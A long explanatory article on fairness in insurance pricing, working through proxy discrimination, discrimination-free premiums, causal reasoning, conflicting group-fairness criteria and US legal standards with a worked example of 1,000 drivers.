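The formula does not determine the fixed weights, but in the pool the choice matters little. If w is the weight on group B, city drivers pay 300 + 100w and country drivers pay 200 + 100w, so w changes the total collected but not the gap of 100 between them. With w = 0.3, the premiums are 330 and 230, which leaves the insurer 20,000 short of its expected claims. Adding 20 to every premium closes the shortfall and restores the premiums of 350 and 250. Multiplying every premium by 300/280 also closes it, but gives about 354 and 246.

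The weights matter more when the protected characteristic has a larger effect on some people's losses than on others'. Lindholm and colleagues give an invented health insurance example with these claims per policy a year:

| | Women | Men | Unaware | Discrimination-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 0.176 | 0.184 |
| Difference | 0.027 | 0.007 | 0.053 | 0.016 |

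About 85% of the smokers are women, against 30% of the non-smokers, so the unaware figures for smokers and non-smokers differ by 0.053. That is about twice the difference that smoking makes among women and seven times the difference among men. Weighting women by their 44.8% share of the portfolio, as in the last column, reduces the difference to 0.016. But a regulator could get any difference between 0.007 and 0.027 by choosing other weights, and all of them would be free of proxy effects by this definition. The argument for using portfolio shares as the default comes from causal reasoning, which has its own difficulties.

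Premiums weighted by portfolio shares also fall slightly short here, covering 110.8 claims when the portfolio had 112. Lindholm and colleagues suggest that an insurer can spread the shortfall equally, spread it in proportion to the premiums, or shift the weights as little as possible until the total is right. Here, that last correction means raising the weight on women to 48.3%. They note that an equal adjustment can in principle push some premiums below zero. In their larger simulation, the shortfall was only about 0.2% of the total.

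Sometimes an insurer cannot calculate the premium. If every B driver lived in the city and every A driver in the country, the insurer would have no claims showing what an A driver in the city costs. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of education records that list girls' colleges and boys' colleges. The insurer can drop the college variable or assume that sex changes costs by the same percentage at every college, but no claims data could confirm that assumption.

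The same measurement can mean different things in different groups. Men and women tend to have different waist-to-hip ratios, so a ratio that is ordinary for one sex may be a sign of health risk for the other. Averaging men's and women's costs at the same ratio would then combine people in quite different health. Lindholm and colleagues say that insurers may need to put such measurements on a common scale before averaging costs.

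### Getting data on the protected characteristic

The most awkward practical requirement is that an insurer must know people's group to stop it from affecting their premiums. Estimating μ(X, d) requires claims records that include D, although the insurer does not need to ask for D when someone requests a quote, because the final formula uses only X. Lindholm and colleagues expect collecting D to be feasible for sex and much harder for religion or sexual orientation. Customers may find the questions intrusive and answer untruthfully, and collecting the answers may invite a legal challenge.

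One response is to use partial records. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), by the same four authors, presents a single neural network that predicts both the claims cost and the protected characteristic. The network can learn from policies whether or not the policyholder's protected characteristic is recorded.

*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) describes a scheme, first published in 2025, that keeps data on customers' protected characteristics away from the insurer. A trusted third party holds a record of each customer's group, with random errors deliberately added so that no single entry reveals much. The insurer sends this party its claims data and a transformed version of the permitted variables. The third party fits a separate loss model for each group, averages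 the models with fixed weights, and sends back the results.

Errors in the group labels have to be corrected for. Suppose that 10% of the labels in the pool are wrong, regardless of the driver's territory or claims. Among country drivers, those labeled A then cost about 203 on average and those labeled B about 269, because each set contains some members of the other group. Someone who trusted the labels and averaged the two groups with equal weights would charge 364 in the city and 236 in the country, which would bring back nearly half of the proxy effect. A third party that knows the error rate can recover the true figures of 200 and 300 from 203 and 269. Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for this kind of correction, whether the error rate is known or has to be estimated.

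Their scheme protects privacy well if customers trust the third party and if the labels were accurate before anyone added noise. It does not help where nobody has collected the characteristic.

### What a causal graph adds

Everything so far relies on statistical association. The claims data show that B drivers cost 100 more than A drivers in the same territory, and that they more often live in the city, but not why. Anyone who draws a *causal graph*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, has to commit to an explanation.

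In the pool, an arrow straight from group to claims would represent a *direct effect*, one that does not pass through territory. Group might also affect claims through territory, which would then be a *mediator*. For example, if country landlords refuse to rent to B drivers, group influences where people live and therefore their claims. Alternatively, group and territory might share a *common cause*. If the groups are religions, the town where people grew up could influence both their religion and where they live now.

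Under the counterfactual standard in Hardy's *Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2023), a premium is fair if it would be the same had the protected characteristic D been different. In Hardy's example, Tom and Jane have identical careers and retire at 65 with $1 million each. Tom's fund buys a pension of $6,500 a month and Jane's buys $5,000. Jane would have received more had she been a man, so her pension fails the test. The test is easy to apply here because the example assumes identical careers. In real life, someone applying it would also have to ask whether Jane would have had the same career had she been a man.

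What the drivers should pay depends on the same question. Suppose that landlords' refusals explain why B drivers live in the city. Belonging to B then raises a driver's expected loss by 100 directly and by another 60 through territory, because 80% of B drivers live in the city and only 20% would if they belonged to A. Any price difference between city and country therefore fails the strict counterfactual test. An insurer that can use only territory must charge everyone 300. Suppose instead that the claims data are the same but the link between group and territory comes from the towns where people grew up. Changing only a driver's group would then leave their address unchanged, so premiums of 350 in the city and 250 in the country pass the test.

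People who accept the first story can still think that insurers should be allowed to charge for territory, because city traffic causes accidents whoever is driving. *A Discrimination-Free Premium under a Causal Framework* (Araiza Iturria, Hardy and Marriott, 2024) separates the paths by which a protected characteristic affects losses. Zhang and colleagues describe this method as a version of the counterfactual test applied to particular paths. In the pool, blocking only the direct path gives premiums of 350 and 250, while also blocking the path through territory gives 300. *A Fair Price to Pay* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) likewise uses a graph to define direct and indirect discrimination. These methods make the disagreement precise, but somebody still has to decide which paths are legitimate.

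Causal reasoning also provides the argument for portfolio shares as weights. Take a graph in which group affects both territory and claims, territory affects claims, and no unmeasured factor affects more than one of the three. The joint probability of the three variables then splits into

p(y, x, d) = p(y | x, d) p(x | d) p(d).

If someone set a driver's territory to x by decree, group would no longer influence territory, so we delete the middle term and are left with p(y | x, d) p(d). The mean of Y under this distribution is Σ μ(x, d) P(D = d), which is the discrimination-free premium with portfolio shares as weights. Under these assumptions, the difference of 100 between 350 and 250 is the effect of living in the city.

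Nobody can verify those assumptions from claims data. If people who drive long distances tend to live in the country, for example, the 100 mixes the effects of territory and mileage. Lindholm and colleagues note that car insurers often use more than 50 variables, which makes a credible graph hard to draw, and stress that their definition does not need one. But without the graph, the discrimination-free premium is only a rule for averaging, and there is less reason to choose one set of weights over another.

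*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva, 2017) gives the example of an insurer that knows the color of a car but not how aggressively its owner drives. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, so a surcharge on red cars makes them pay more, even though they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents.

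Suppose each race has 500 drivers, half of them aggressive, and that an aggressive driver costs the insurer 420 and a calm one 180. The average cost per driver is then 300 in both races. In the race that likes red, 200 aggressive and 100 calm drivers have red cars. In the other race, 150 aggressive and 50 calm drivers do. The unaware premium is 348 for a red car and 252 for any other, so drivers pay an average of 309.6 in the race that likes red and 290.4 in the other. The discrimination-free premiums are 350 and 250, which change the averages to 310 and 290 and widen the gap from 19.2 to 20.

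A red car is weaker evidence of aggression in a race whose members often choose red anyway, so red-car owners of that race cost 340 on average, and those of the other race cost 360. Most red-car owners belonged to the race with the lower average, which made the unaware premium for red cars slightly lower. Fixed weights remove that discount. Best-estimate premiums, which use race openly, would charge both races 300 on average. Kusner and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear model of this story, in which predictions from color alone fail the counterfactual test but predictions from color and race together pass it. An insurer that may not use race cannot adopt that solution. "Discrimination-free" therefore describes premiums that involve no inference about group, and such premiums can still fail the counterfactual test.

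### Measuring the proxy effect

Regulators and insurers may want to know how large the problem is before they change any prices. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, propose a single number for a whole portfolio. They count a premium as free of proxy discrimination if it has the form

c + Σ v(d) μ(X, d),

where the constant c and the weights v(d) are the same for everybody, no weight is negative, and the weights add up to at most 1. This covers the discrimination-free premiums of 2022, flat premiums, and mixtures of the two. The measure, called PD, is the average squared distance between the insurer's premium and the nearest premium of this form, divided by the variance of the insurer's premium. It runs from 0 to 1.

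For the unaware premiums of 380 and 220, the nearest premiums of this form are 350 and 250. Each unaware premium differs from the nearest one by 30, so the average squared distance is 900. The variance of the unaware premium is 80² = 6,400, and PD is 900/6,400, or about 0.14. In a real motor portfolio with data on ethnicity, the researchers found a PD of about 0.003. An analyst with a good estimate of μ(X, d) can calculate PD for any list of prices without knowing how the insurer set them. The researchers also divide the total among the permitted variables to find which contribute most.

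PD can be high even when prices involve no inference about group, because it counts any price difference beyond the difference in claims costs, whatever its source. Suppose that A and B drivers are spread evenly over both territories, so that a driver's group cannot be inferred from an address, and that the insurer charges 450 in the city and 150 in the country because city customers seldom compare prices. PD is then 100²/150², or 0.44. Such pricing may well be at fault, but for a different reason than inferring group from address.

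PD can also be zero when group does affect the price. If the pool is reversed, with 400 of the B drivers in the country and 400 of the A drivers in the city, the unaware premiums become 320 and 280, because the lower costs of the people who live in the city partly offset the city's higher costs. The discrimination-free premiums are still 350 and 250, so the proxy effect is still 30 in size. But PD is 0, because 320 and 280 are a mixture of those premiums and a flat 300. Lindholm and colleagues find the same result in their own example. They say that, for unaware premiums, setting c to zero and requiring the weights to add up to exactly 1 would tighten the definition and detect this case.

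*Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) separates a variable's direct influence on the premium from its influence by proxy. It defines a function ν(x, x′) that combines the costs for profile x with the group probabilities for profile x′. When the two profiles are the same, ν equals the unaware premium. In the original pool, ν(country, country) is 220. With city costs but the country's mix of groups, ν(city, country) is 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 400 = 320. With city costs and the city's mix, ν(city, city) is 380. Moving from the country to the city therefore adds 100 directly and 60 by proxy. In the reversed pool, the same move adds 100 directly and subtracts 60 by proxy, so the method detects the effect that PD misses.

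For continuous variables such as age, Abootalebi and colleagues measure the two effects by the slope of ν in each of its arguments. Most rating factors are categories, which have no slope, so the researchers first convert them into positions on continuous scales. Unlike PD, the method explains only the unaware premium and cannot assess an arbitrary list of prices.

Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, set prices so that a small proportional change in the protected characteristic has no effect on the premium. They do this by looking for the set of probabilities closest to the real ones under which the effect is zero. With several protected characteristics, such a set may not exist. In that case, they solve the problem for each characteristic separately and combine the answers.

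A proportional change makes sense for a number such as age. For sex or ethnicity, someone must first assign numbers to the categories, and Miao and Pesenti acknowledge that this choice is often arbitrary. They also require that expected losses, given the permitted variables, stay the same under the new probabilities, to avoid cross-subsidies. Taken literally, this requires an insurer that charges exactly the expected loss to keep charging the unaware premium, 380 and 220 in the pool. Their method can change only premiums that include a charge beyond the expected loss, such as one for customers whose losses are especially uncertain. The discrimination-free premium removes the proxy effect but allows a larger cross-subsidy.

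## Comparing premiums across groups: the formal criteria and why they conflict

Under the discrimination-free premium, B drivers in the pool of 1,000 pay 330 on average and A drivers pay 270. No driver's premium depends on their group, but more B drivers live in the city. Machine learning researchers have developed several formulas for deciding when such a difference between groups is a problem.

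Dolman and Semenovich (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, trace much of this work to a dispute about criminal justice. In 2016 the news site ProPublica criticized COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind it replied that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both sides had the data right but used different criteria. When groups reoffend at different rates, both criteria can hold only in trivial cases.

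### The criteria

Let π be the premium, Y the claims cost and D the group. *Demographic parity* in its weak form requires the same average premium in each group:

E[π | D = A] = E[π | D = B].

The strong form requires the whole distribution of premiums to match across groups so that, for example, the same share of each group pays more than 350. Neither form accounts for what each group costs to insure.

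*Conditional demographic parity* compares only people who share certain legitimate rating factors, Z:

E[π | Z, D = A] = E[π | Z, D = B].

Dolman and Semenovich describe this as a sliding scale. If Z is empty, the criterion is ordinary demographic parity. If Z contains every permitted variable, any premium calculated without D passes, however strongly those variables act as proxies for D. Most of the disagreement is therefore about which variables belong in Z.

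*Equalized odds*, also called separation, compares people whose claims turned out the same:

E[π | Y = y, D = A] = E[π | Y = y, D = B] for every y.

*Sufficiency* works the other way round. It compares the losses of people who pay the same premium:

E[Y | π = p, D = A] = E[Y | π = p, D = B] for every p.

A stricter version also requires both averages to equal p. The company behind COMPAS was relying on sufficiency, and ProPublica on equalized odds.

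*Equal loss ratios* require each group to get back the same share of its premiums in claims:

E[Y | D = A] / E[π | D = A] = E[Y | D = B] / E[π | D = B].

This is the easiest criterion to check, because it needs only each group's total claims and total premiums.

Dolman and Semenovich add one of their own, *actuarial group fairness*. It compares people with the same true expected loss, μ:

E[π | μ, D = A] = E[π | μ, D = B].

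They proposed it because a driver's claims in any one year depend largely on luck, which makes equalized odds a poor fit for insurance. However, nobody observes μ, and any estimate of it depends on the variables used.

All of these can be calculated in the pool, where every expected loss is known. For equalized odds, suppose again that every claim costs 3,000 and no driver makes more than one.

| | Best-estimate | Unaware | Discrimination-free | Flat |
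|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average premium: B, A | 380, 220 | 348, 252 | 330, 270 | 300, 300 |
| Premium in the country: B, A | 300, 200 | 220, 220 | 250, 250 | 300, 300 |
| Average premium of drivers who claim: B, A | 384, 227 | 355, 264 | 334, 277 | 300, 300 |
| Premium of drivers with an expected loss of 300: B, A | 300, 300 | 220, 380 | 250, 350 | 300, 300 |
| Extra expected loss of B drivers at the same premium | 0 | 100 | 100 | 160 |
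| Loss ratio: B, A | 100%, 100% | 109%, 87% | 115%, 81% | 127%, 73% |

The third row is almost the same as the first because a single claim is such weak evidence of a driver's risk. Dolman and Semenovich make the general point that, under the usual model of how claims arise, equalized odds is nearly the same as demographic parity.

Which group is at a disadvantage under the unaware premium depends on whether we use the first or the fourth row. B drivers pay 96 more on average (first row), but among drivers with an expected loss of 300, A drivers pay 160 more (fourth row).

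### Why no premium passes every test

From left to right in the table, the gap in average premiums narrows from 160 to 96, 60 and 0, while the gap in loss ratios widens from 0 to 22, 34 and 53 percentage points. Two groups can have both equal average premiums and equal loss ratios only if they cost the same on average. Here, if both groups pay the same average premium m, B's loss ratio is 380/m and A's is 220/m, so B's is 1.73 times A's whatever m is.

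Strong demographic parity and sufficiency conflict for a similar reason. A group's average loss is the average of its mean losses at each premium, weighted by the share of the group that pays that premium. Strong parity requires both groups to have the same weights, and sufficiency requires them to have the same mean loss at each premium. Together they would make the groups' average losses equal, but here those are 380 and 220.

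Sufficiency also conflicts with a ban on using group. If an insurer that knows only territory charges two prices, one for each territory, the B drivers who pay each price cost 100 more than the others who pay it. If it charges everyone one price, the B drivers cost 160 more. So no premium based on territory alone can satisfy sufficiency. The best-estimate premium does, but it has to use group.

Both groups of drivers can therefore cite correct figures when they complain about the unaware premium. B drivers can object that they pay 38% more than A drivers, and A drivers that they get back 87 cents in claims for every dollar they pay, while B drivers get back $1.09.

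Two groups can also have equal loss ratios even when individual premiums are wrong, because overcharges and undercharges within a group can cancel. Suppose the insurer keeps the best-estimate premiums for B drivers but charges A drivers 175 in the country and 400 in the city. Both groups' loss ratios are still 100%, but an A driver in the city now pays 400 for cover worth 300, the same premium that a B driver in the city pays for cover worth 400.

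### Building parity into the premium

The simplest way to equalize average premiums is to change every premium in a group by the same amount. Starting from the best-estimate premiums, the insurer adds 80 for A drivers and subtracts 80 for B drivers, so both groups average 300. In the country, A drivers then pay 280 and B drivers pay 220. In the city, they pay 380 and 320. An A driver now pays 60 more than a neighbor in group B who is otherwise identical, even though the A driver costs the insurer less.

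*Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing* (2023) includes a version in which an insurer corrects only part of the difference. Larger corrections bring the groups closer together but make the premiums less accurate. In the pool, a shift of 50 instead of 80 produces the discrimination-free premium, which is 250 for everyone in the country and 350 for everyone in the city. Shifts up to 50 reduce the price difference between neighbors, but any further shift charges A drivers extra to make up for more B drivers living in the city. People who favor a shift of 50 may well object to a larger one.

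A uniform shift equalizes the averages but not the distributions. To achieve strong parity, researchers use *optimal transport*, a branch of mathematics that finds the least costly way to turn one distribution into another. The method places each driver in the ranking of their own group's premiums, finds the premium at the same rank in the other group, and averages the two. Boonen, Fan and Quan (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing*, write the new premium of an A driver as

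P(D = A) μ(X, A) + P(D = B) F_B⁻¹(F_A(μ(X, A))),

where F_A converts an A driver's best-estimate premium into a rank and F_B⁻¹ converts that rank into a premium for B.

In this pool, the method charges 250 to a fifth of each group, 300 to three fifths and 350 to the remaining fifth. The 400 A drivers in the country all have the same best-estimate premium, so the insurer has to split them at random, and 100 pay 250 while 300 pay 300. Every B driver in the country pays 250. In the city, every A driver pays 350, while 300 of the B drivers pay 300 and the other 100 pay 350. With dozens of rating factors, ties would be rare and the random splitting would mostly disappear, but neighbors from different groups would still pay different premiums.

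*A fair price to pay* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) calls such premiums *corrective*. Despite these oddities, they are the most accurate premiums that satisfy strong parity. Their average squared distance from expected losses is 7,000, compared with 8,000 for the flat premium.

If the insurer may not use a customer's group when it quotes a price, it can charge the *hyperaware* premium, which is the average corrective premium among people with the same values of the permitted variables. In the pool, this is 280 in the country and 320 in the city. Drivers who live in the same area again pay the same premium, but the group averages are no longer equal, at 312 for B drivers and 288 for A drivers. City drivers pay only 40 more than country drivers, although living in the city adds 100 to any driver's expected loss.

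Lindholm and colleagues also object that parity depends on who else an insurer covers. A rival whose A and B drivers are spread evenly over both territories could charge 350 in the city and 250 in the country and satisfy parity. The first insurer, if it may price only by territory, would have to charge everyone 300. Two companies selling the same cover to the same kinds of driver would have to treat territory differently, and each would have to change its prices if its mix of customers changed. A regulator could instead define parity across the whole market, but an individual insurer might then fail the test through no choice of its own.

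### A simple price that fails three criteria

Lindholm and colleagues also apply the criteria to an example in which the protected characteristic is easy to guess but adds nothing to the prediction of losses, so the right price seems obvious. There are two permitted variables, X₁ and X₂, and a protected one, D, all normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ and X₂ are independent, but D has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂. Claims are normally distributed with mean X₁ and variance 1 + X₂². They can be negative, so they are easier to understand as differences from some average. The best-estimate, unaware and discrimination-free premiums all equal X₁, so there is no proxy effect.

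This premium fails strong demographic parity because X₁ has a correlation of 0.1 with D. People with high values of D tend to have slightly higher X₁, so they pay slightly more on average.

The premium fails equalized odds, which in the strong form used here requires the premium to have the same distribution among people with the same claims, whatever their value of D. Among people whose claims equal 0, the variance of the premium is 0.604, but among those who also have D = 0, it is 0.520.

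The premium violates sufficiency if the criterion covers the whole distribution of losses, but satisfies it if the criterion covers only averages, as in the formula above. Among people who pay the same premium, average claims are the same whatever their D, but the spread of claims differs because it depends on X₂, which the premium leaves out and D reveals fairly well. At a premium of 0, the variance of claims is about 1.2 for people with D = 0 and about 4.5 for people with D = 2. This difference would matter to an insurer that charges extra for uncertain losses, because the extra charge would vary with D.

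Lindholm and colleagues conclude that the three criteria rule out many reasonable prices. They also conjecture that the results depend on how D correlates with X₁ and X₂. If D were related to X₂ but not X₁, the same price would pass parity but fail the other two criteria. If D were related only to X₁, the price would pass only sufficiency.

The example is a good argument against treating parity as a cure for proxy effects, because parity fails here even though there are no proxy effects. It is less effective against people who want parity for its own sake. They may not accept that a price is uncontroversial just because it follows expected losses, particularly if one group has higher values of X₁ for unjust reasons.

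### The case for sufficiency

In *Fairness and Risk*, Baumann and Loi (2023) argue that private insurers should use sufficiency rather than parity. They assume that private insurance involves only chance solidarity, so nobody expects low-risk customers to subsidize high-risk ones.

Baumann and Loi's argument against parity begins with Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike, which they take to mean charging people with the same risk the same price. In the pool, four fifths of A drivers have an expected loss of 200, four fifths of B drivers have an expected loss of 400, and the remaining fifth of each group has an expected loss of 300. If drivers with the same expected loss pay the same premium, the group averages can match only if drivers with an expected loss of 200 pay as much as those with an expected loss of 400. An insurer that wants parity without treating equal risks differently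 is therefore pushed toward a flat premium, which Baumann and Loi rule out for private insurance because of adverse selection.

They reject equalized odds because insurance exists to stop people's costs from depending on whether they have an accident, so it would be odd to judge its fairness by sorting people according to whether they had one.

The positive case for sufficiency is that people who pay the same premium should get cover of the same value. Suppose men and women each pay $800, but the men's expected claims are twice the women's. Baumann and Loi compare this to a baker who gives men twice as much bread as women for the same price. On this view, cover is worth what the insurer can expect to pay out, so people who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims, whatever their group.

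An analyst can test sufficiency with premiums and claims, without knowing anyone's true risk, but the test needs a lot of data. In the pool, B drivers in the country cost 100 more than A drivers who pay the same unaware premium. With one year of claims, the standard error of that difference is about 98, so an analyst could easily miss it. With ten times as many drivers, the standard error would be about 31. As Baumann and Loi acknowledge, failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none.

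A bigger weakness is that sufficiency compares only people who pay the same premium. If an insurer charged every A driver 150 and every B driver 450, there would be no A and B drivers to compare. The insurer would pass even though B drivers would pay 70 more than they cost on average and A drivers 70 less. It would fail the stricter version, which also requires losses to equal the premium.

Baumann and Loi's test suggests that sufficiency can be hard to achieve when the law bans insurers from using the protected characteristic. They used 678,013 French motor policies and predicted claims from the power and fuel type of the car, the driver's age, population density and region. They treated the age of the car, under ten years or not, as a stand-in for a protected characteristic and left it out of the model. The premiums failed sufficiency, to the disadvantage of people with newer cars. Adding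 the age of the car to the model removed the systematic difference and slightly improved the predictions. They caution that this remedy may not work with other data or models.

An insurer can use that remedy for the age of a car, but not for a trait that the law forbids it to price. It might instead find permitted variables that explain the difference. If B drivers cost more only because they drive more, the insurer could add mileage to its pricing. Drivers who pay the same premium would then have the same expected losses in both groups, even though the insurer doesn't price by group. B drivers would still pay 160 more on average, so parity would still fail. If no permitted variable explains the difference, the insurer has to violate either the ban or the criterion.

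Baumann and Loi's argument is also weaker under a ban, because it assumes that nobody requires A drivers to share the extra cost of B drivers. A ban makes them share it unless a permitted variable explains that cost. The argument is strongest where the law lets insurers price freely, or as a reason to oppose a ban. Where a ban is in force, sufficiency can still show who is subsidizing whom, but a failure to meet it is partly what the legislature asked for.

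### Choosing a point between the extremes

Because the criteria conflict, some researchers look for a compromise. Boonen and colleagues scored premiums on four objectives at once. They measured accuracy by the typical size of the prediction error, and group fairness by the ratio of women's average premium to men's. For individual fairness, they measured how sharply the premium changes between nearly identical people. For counterfactual fairness, they estimated the median difference between the premiums of comparable women and men.

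They then combined two premiums with different strengths. The "orthogonal" premium removes from each permitted variable the part that sex predicts. The "synthetic control" premium is trained on an average of each person's actual claims and an estimate of what they would have claimed as the other sex. A search algorithm found combinations that could not improve on one objective without getting worse on another, and the researchers picked one using weights of 0.3 for each of the first three objectives and 0.1 for the counterfactual one. These are the results for one of their two motor datasets, with 100,000 policies:

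| Premium | Prediction error | Women's premium / men's | Sensitivity to small differences | Median gap, comparable women and men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | 459.1 | 0.74 | 1,398 | −20.0 |
| Unaware | 462.4 | 0.89 | 1,400 | 1.1 |
| Discrimination-free | 461.3 | 0.88 | 1,363 | 1.3 |
| Orthogonal | 465.8 | 0.95 | 1,391 | −6.2 |
| Synthetic control | 462.9 | 0.89 | 1,316 | 0.1 |
| Combined | 462.7 | 0.94 | 1,272 | −1.0 |

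The combined premium has the lowest sensitivity and comes second on both the ratio and the median gap. It is a reasonable compromise if the weights are right, but the weights are a moral choice. Someone who cared mainly about the counterfactual would choose the synthetic control premium.

The first column understates the effect of fairness. Its largest error is only 1.5% above the smallest because most of the error comes from luck. In the pool, the typical error is 896 for the best-estimate premium and 900 for the flat one, a difference of 0.5%, yet switching between them changes the premium by 100 for 800 of the 1,000 drivers. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* reports findings by the actuarial researcher Fei Huang that a loss of accuracy below 1% can reduce an insurer's profit by 3% to more than 4%, and that some customers gain while others lose even when the average effect on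 them looks small. Huang would rather compare fairness with customers' welfare than with accuracy. She also warns that a fair estimate of costs does not guarantee a fair final price, because insurers adjust prices for demand afterwards.

In *A Multi-Criteria Fair Gaussian Regressor for Insurance Premium*, Jamotton and Hainaut (2026) build the compromise into the model itself, which can enforce demographic parity and similar treatment of similar policies at the same time.

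*α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) reduces the choice to a single number, α. Among people with the same permitted variables, the lowest premium must be at least α times the highest, and the group's premiums together must cover its expected losses. Within these limits, the method minimizes the squared prediction error.

With α = 0.8, country drivers in the pool pay 211 if they belong to A and 264 if they belong to B. City drivers pay 317 and 397. As α approaches 0, the premiums approach the best-estimate premiums. At α = 1, drivers in the same area must pay the same, 220 in the country and 380 in the city. These are the unaware premiums, and they still have the proxy effect, though Zhang and colleagues call them "solidarity fair". The groups' average premiums still differ by 96 at α = 1, so no value of α comes near parity. Every value of α below 1 also allows an insurer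 to price by group, which a full ban would prohibit.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, raising α increased the squared error by very different amounts. On simulated data, the error hardly changed up to α = 0.4, then roughly doubled by 0.6 and doubled again by 0.8. On US health insurance data, with sex as the protected characteristic, it stayed at 10.4 up to α = 0.6 and was only 10.7 at 0.8, but reached 17.0 at 0.99. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a high α is easier to defend where the error rises little. That is sensible, but the error probably stays flat because men's and women's expected costs are already within the limit, in which case the limit also brings little benefit to anyone.

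They also found that discrimination-free premiums fell short of expected losses, while α-fair premiums covered them. Closing the shortfall would not satisfy their requirement that each set of similar customers pay enough to cover its own expected losses. In the pool, the discrimination-free premium raises the right total, but city drivers pay 350 and cost 380, so country drivers subsidize them. The requirement rules out any such subsidy, and therefore the discrimination-free premium.

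*That's Not Fair* rejects the idea that actuarial fairness and solidarity are opposite ends of a line, and treats them as a duality that organizations have to manage together. The pool gives this view some support. The best-estimate and flat premiums both charge 300 to every driver with an expected loss of 300. The unaware and discrimination-free premiums do not, even though their gaps between the groups' average premiums lie between those of the other two. Averaging the best-estimate and flat premiums gives 250, 300 or 350 for drivers with expected losses of 200, 300 or 400. This treats equal risks equally and halves the best-estimate gap between the groups' averages to 80, but it still charges a B driver in the country 50 more than an A driver there, purely because of group.

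## The standards that law and the actuarial profession apply

Lawmakers and regulators have had to decide which price differences to allow, mostly without referring to the formal criteria. Their rules fall into four main kinds, each of which would produce different prices in the pool of 1,000 drivers.

| Standard | What insurers may do | Closest formal criterion | Prices in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
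| Actuarial justification | Use any factor that predicts costs | Sufficiency, in its stricter version | 200, 300 or 400 |
| Ban on a named factor | Use any other factor | Conditional demographic parity, with every permitted variable in Z | 220 or 380 |
| Community rating | Vary the price by product but hardly by person | Demographic parity | 300 |
| Test of outcomes | Keep group differences that are small or that they can justify | Conditional demographic parity, with only some variables in Z | Depends on the test |

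Many insurers must meet several of these standards at once. A US car insurer, for example, has to show that its prices follow costs, and in many states it may not use race to set them.

### Prices that follow costs

Congress left insurance regulation largely to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945. State laws typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An excessive rate gives the insurer too much profit, and an inadequate one may leave it unable to pay claims. These two terms concern the overall level of prices, while the third concerns price differences between customers. *Defining Discrimination in Insurance* (Chibanda, 2022) quotes the definition of unfair discrimination in a model law from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate their rules. Under that definition, rates are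 unfairly discriminatory if, allowing for practical limitations, "price differentials fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected ...".

By this definition, the best-estimate premiums in the pool are fair, but the flat premium is not, because drivers who cost 200 pay the same as drivers who cost 400. An insurer that knows only each driver's territory can still defend prices of 220 and 380, since those are the average costs of the only classes it can distinguish.

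The definition does not mention race or sex. Chibanda points out that neither the 1945 act nor the NAIC's 1947 model law stopped insurers from using a protected characteristic to set prices. The model law only stopped them from restricting cover on such grounds. Without a further rule, an insurer could defend charging by race if its claims data supported the difference in price. States have added such rules unevenly. In car insurance, some prohibit any use of race in rating, while others restrict it only in decisions such as whether to cancel a policy.

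The profession's standards tie the legal phrase to expected cost even more closely. Under the Casualty Actuarial Society's 1988 principles, a rate is not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory if it is an actuarially sound estimate of all the future costs of an individual transfer of risk. An actuary who follows the principles can therefore answer a charge of unfair discrimination by showing that the estimate is sound. Critics who think an accurate price can be unfair cannot express that objection in these terms.

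Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12, the Actuarial Standards Board's 2005 standard on risk classification, calls rates equitable if differences between them reflect material differences in expected cost. Actuaries must show that a characteristic and costs vary together, but they do not have to show that one causes the other. An insurer can therefore use credit scores if people with low scores claim more, even if nobody knows why. Under the standard, actuaries should also consider the applicable law, so a legal ban on a factor takes priority.

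Actuaries usually justify a factor by comparing average costs. In the pool, that comparison would support charging city drivers the full 160 more, including the 60 that is a proxy effect. The cost standard does not require an actuary to separate that 60 from the rest.

### Bans on named factors

Life insurers once had statistics that would justify charging by race under a standard based on cost. In 1881 Prudential cut benefits on the lives of Black adults by a third while collecting the same premiums, citing their higher death rates. Massachusetts banned such distinctions in 1884, and several other northern states followed. In response, some insurers stopped seeking Black customers, which a ban on price differences could not prevent. Parts of the industry kept separate rates for new policies until the 1960s, and some companies collected the higher premiums on old policies for decades after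 that. In 2000 American General agreed to a $206 million settlement over such policies.

The higher death rates were real, but they were due in large part to poverty and segregation. Anyone who thinks the premiums were unjust needs a principle other than matching prices to costs.

Redlining, the practice of refusing or restricting services in whole neighborhoods, was harder to ban because it did not need to involve race openly. Chibanda gives the example of the Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages from 1934. Race was not among the features its underwriters scored, but their manual told them to consider a property's protection from "adverse influences", which included "inharmonious racial groups". Underwriters could also exclude people by race without meaning to. For example, an underwriter who rejected small lots as undesirable would have turned away many minority owners,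 who tended to own smaller lots.

By the late 1960s, many owners in poor urban neighborhoods could not buy ordinary property insurance. In 1968, after riots in several cities, a federal panel recommended special insurance pools to cover them, and many states set these up. During the 1970s, campaigners argued that refusing to insure a neighborhood amounted to refusing its residents because of their race, and insurers replied that claims there were higher. Both sides could be right. A ban on using race could not settle the dispute, because insurers could say that they were using only location.

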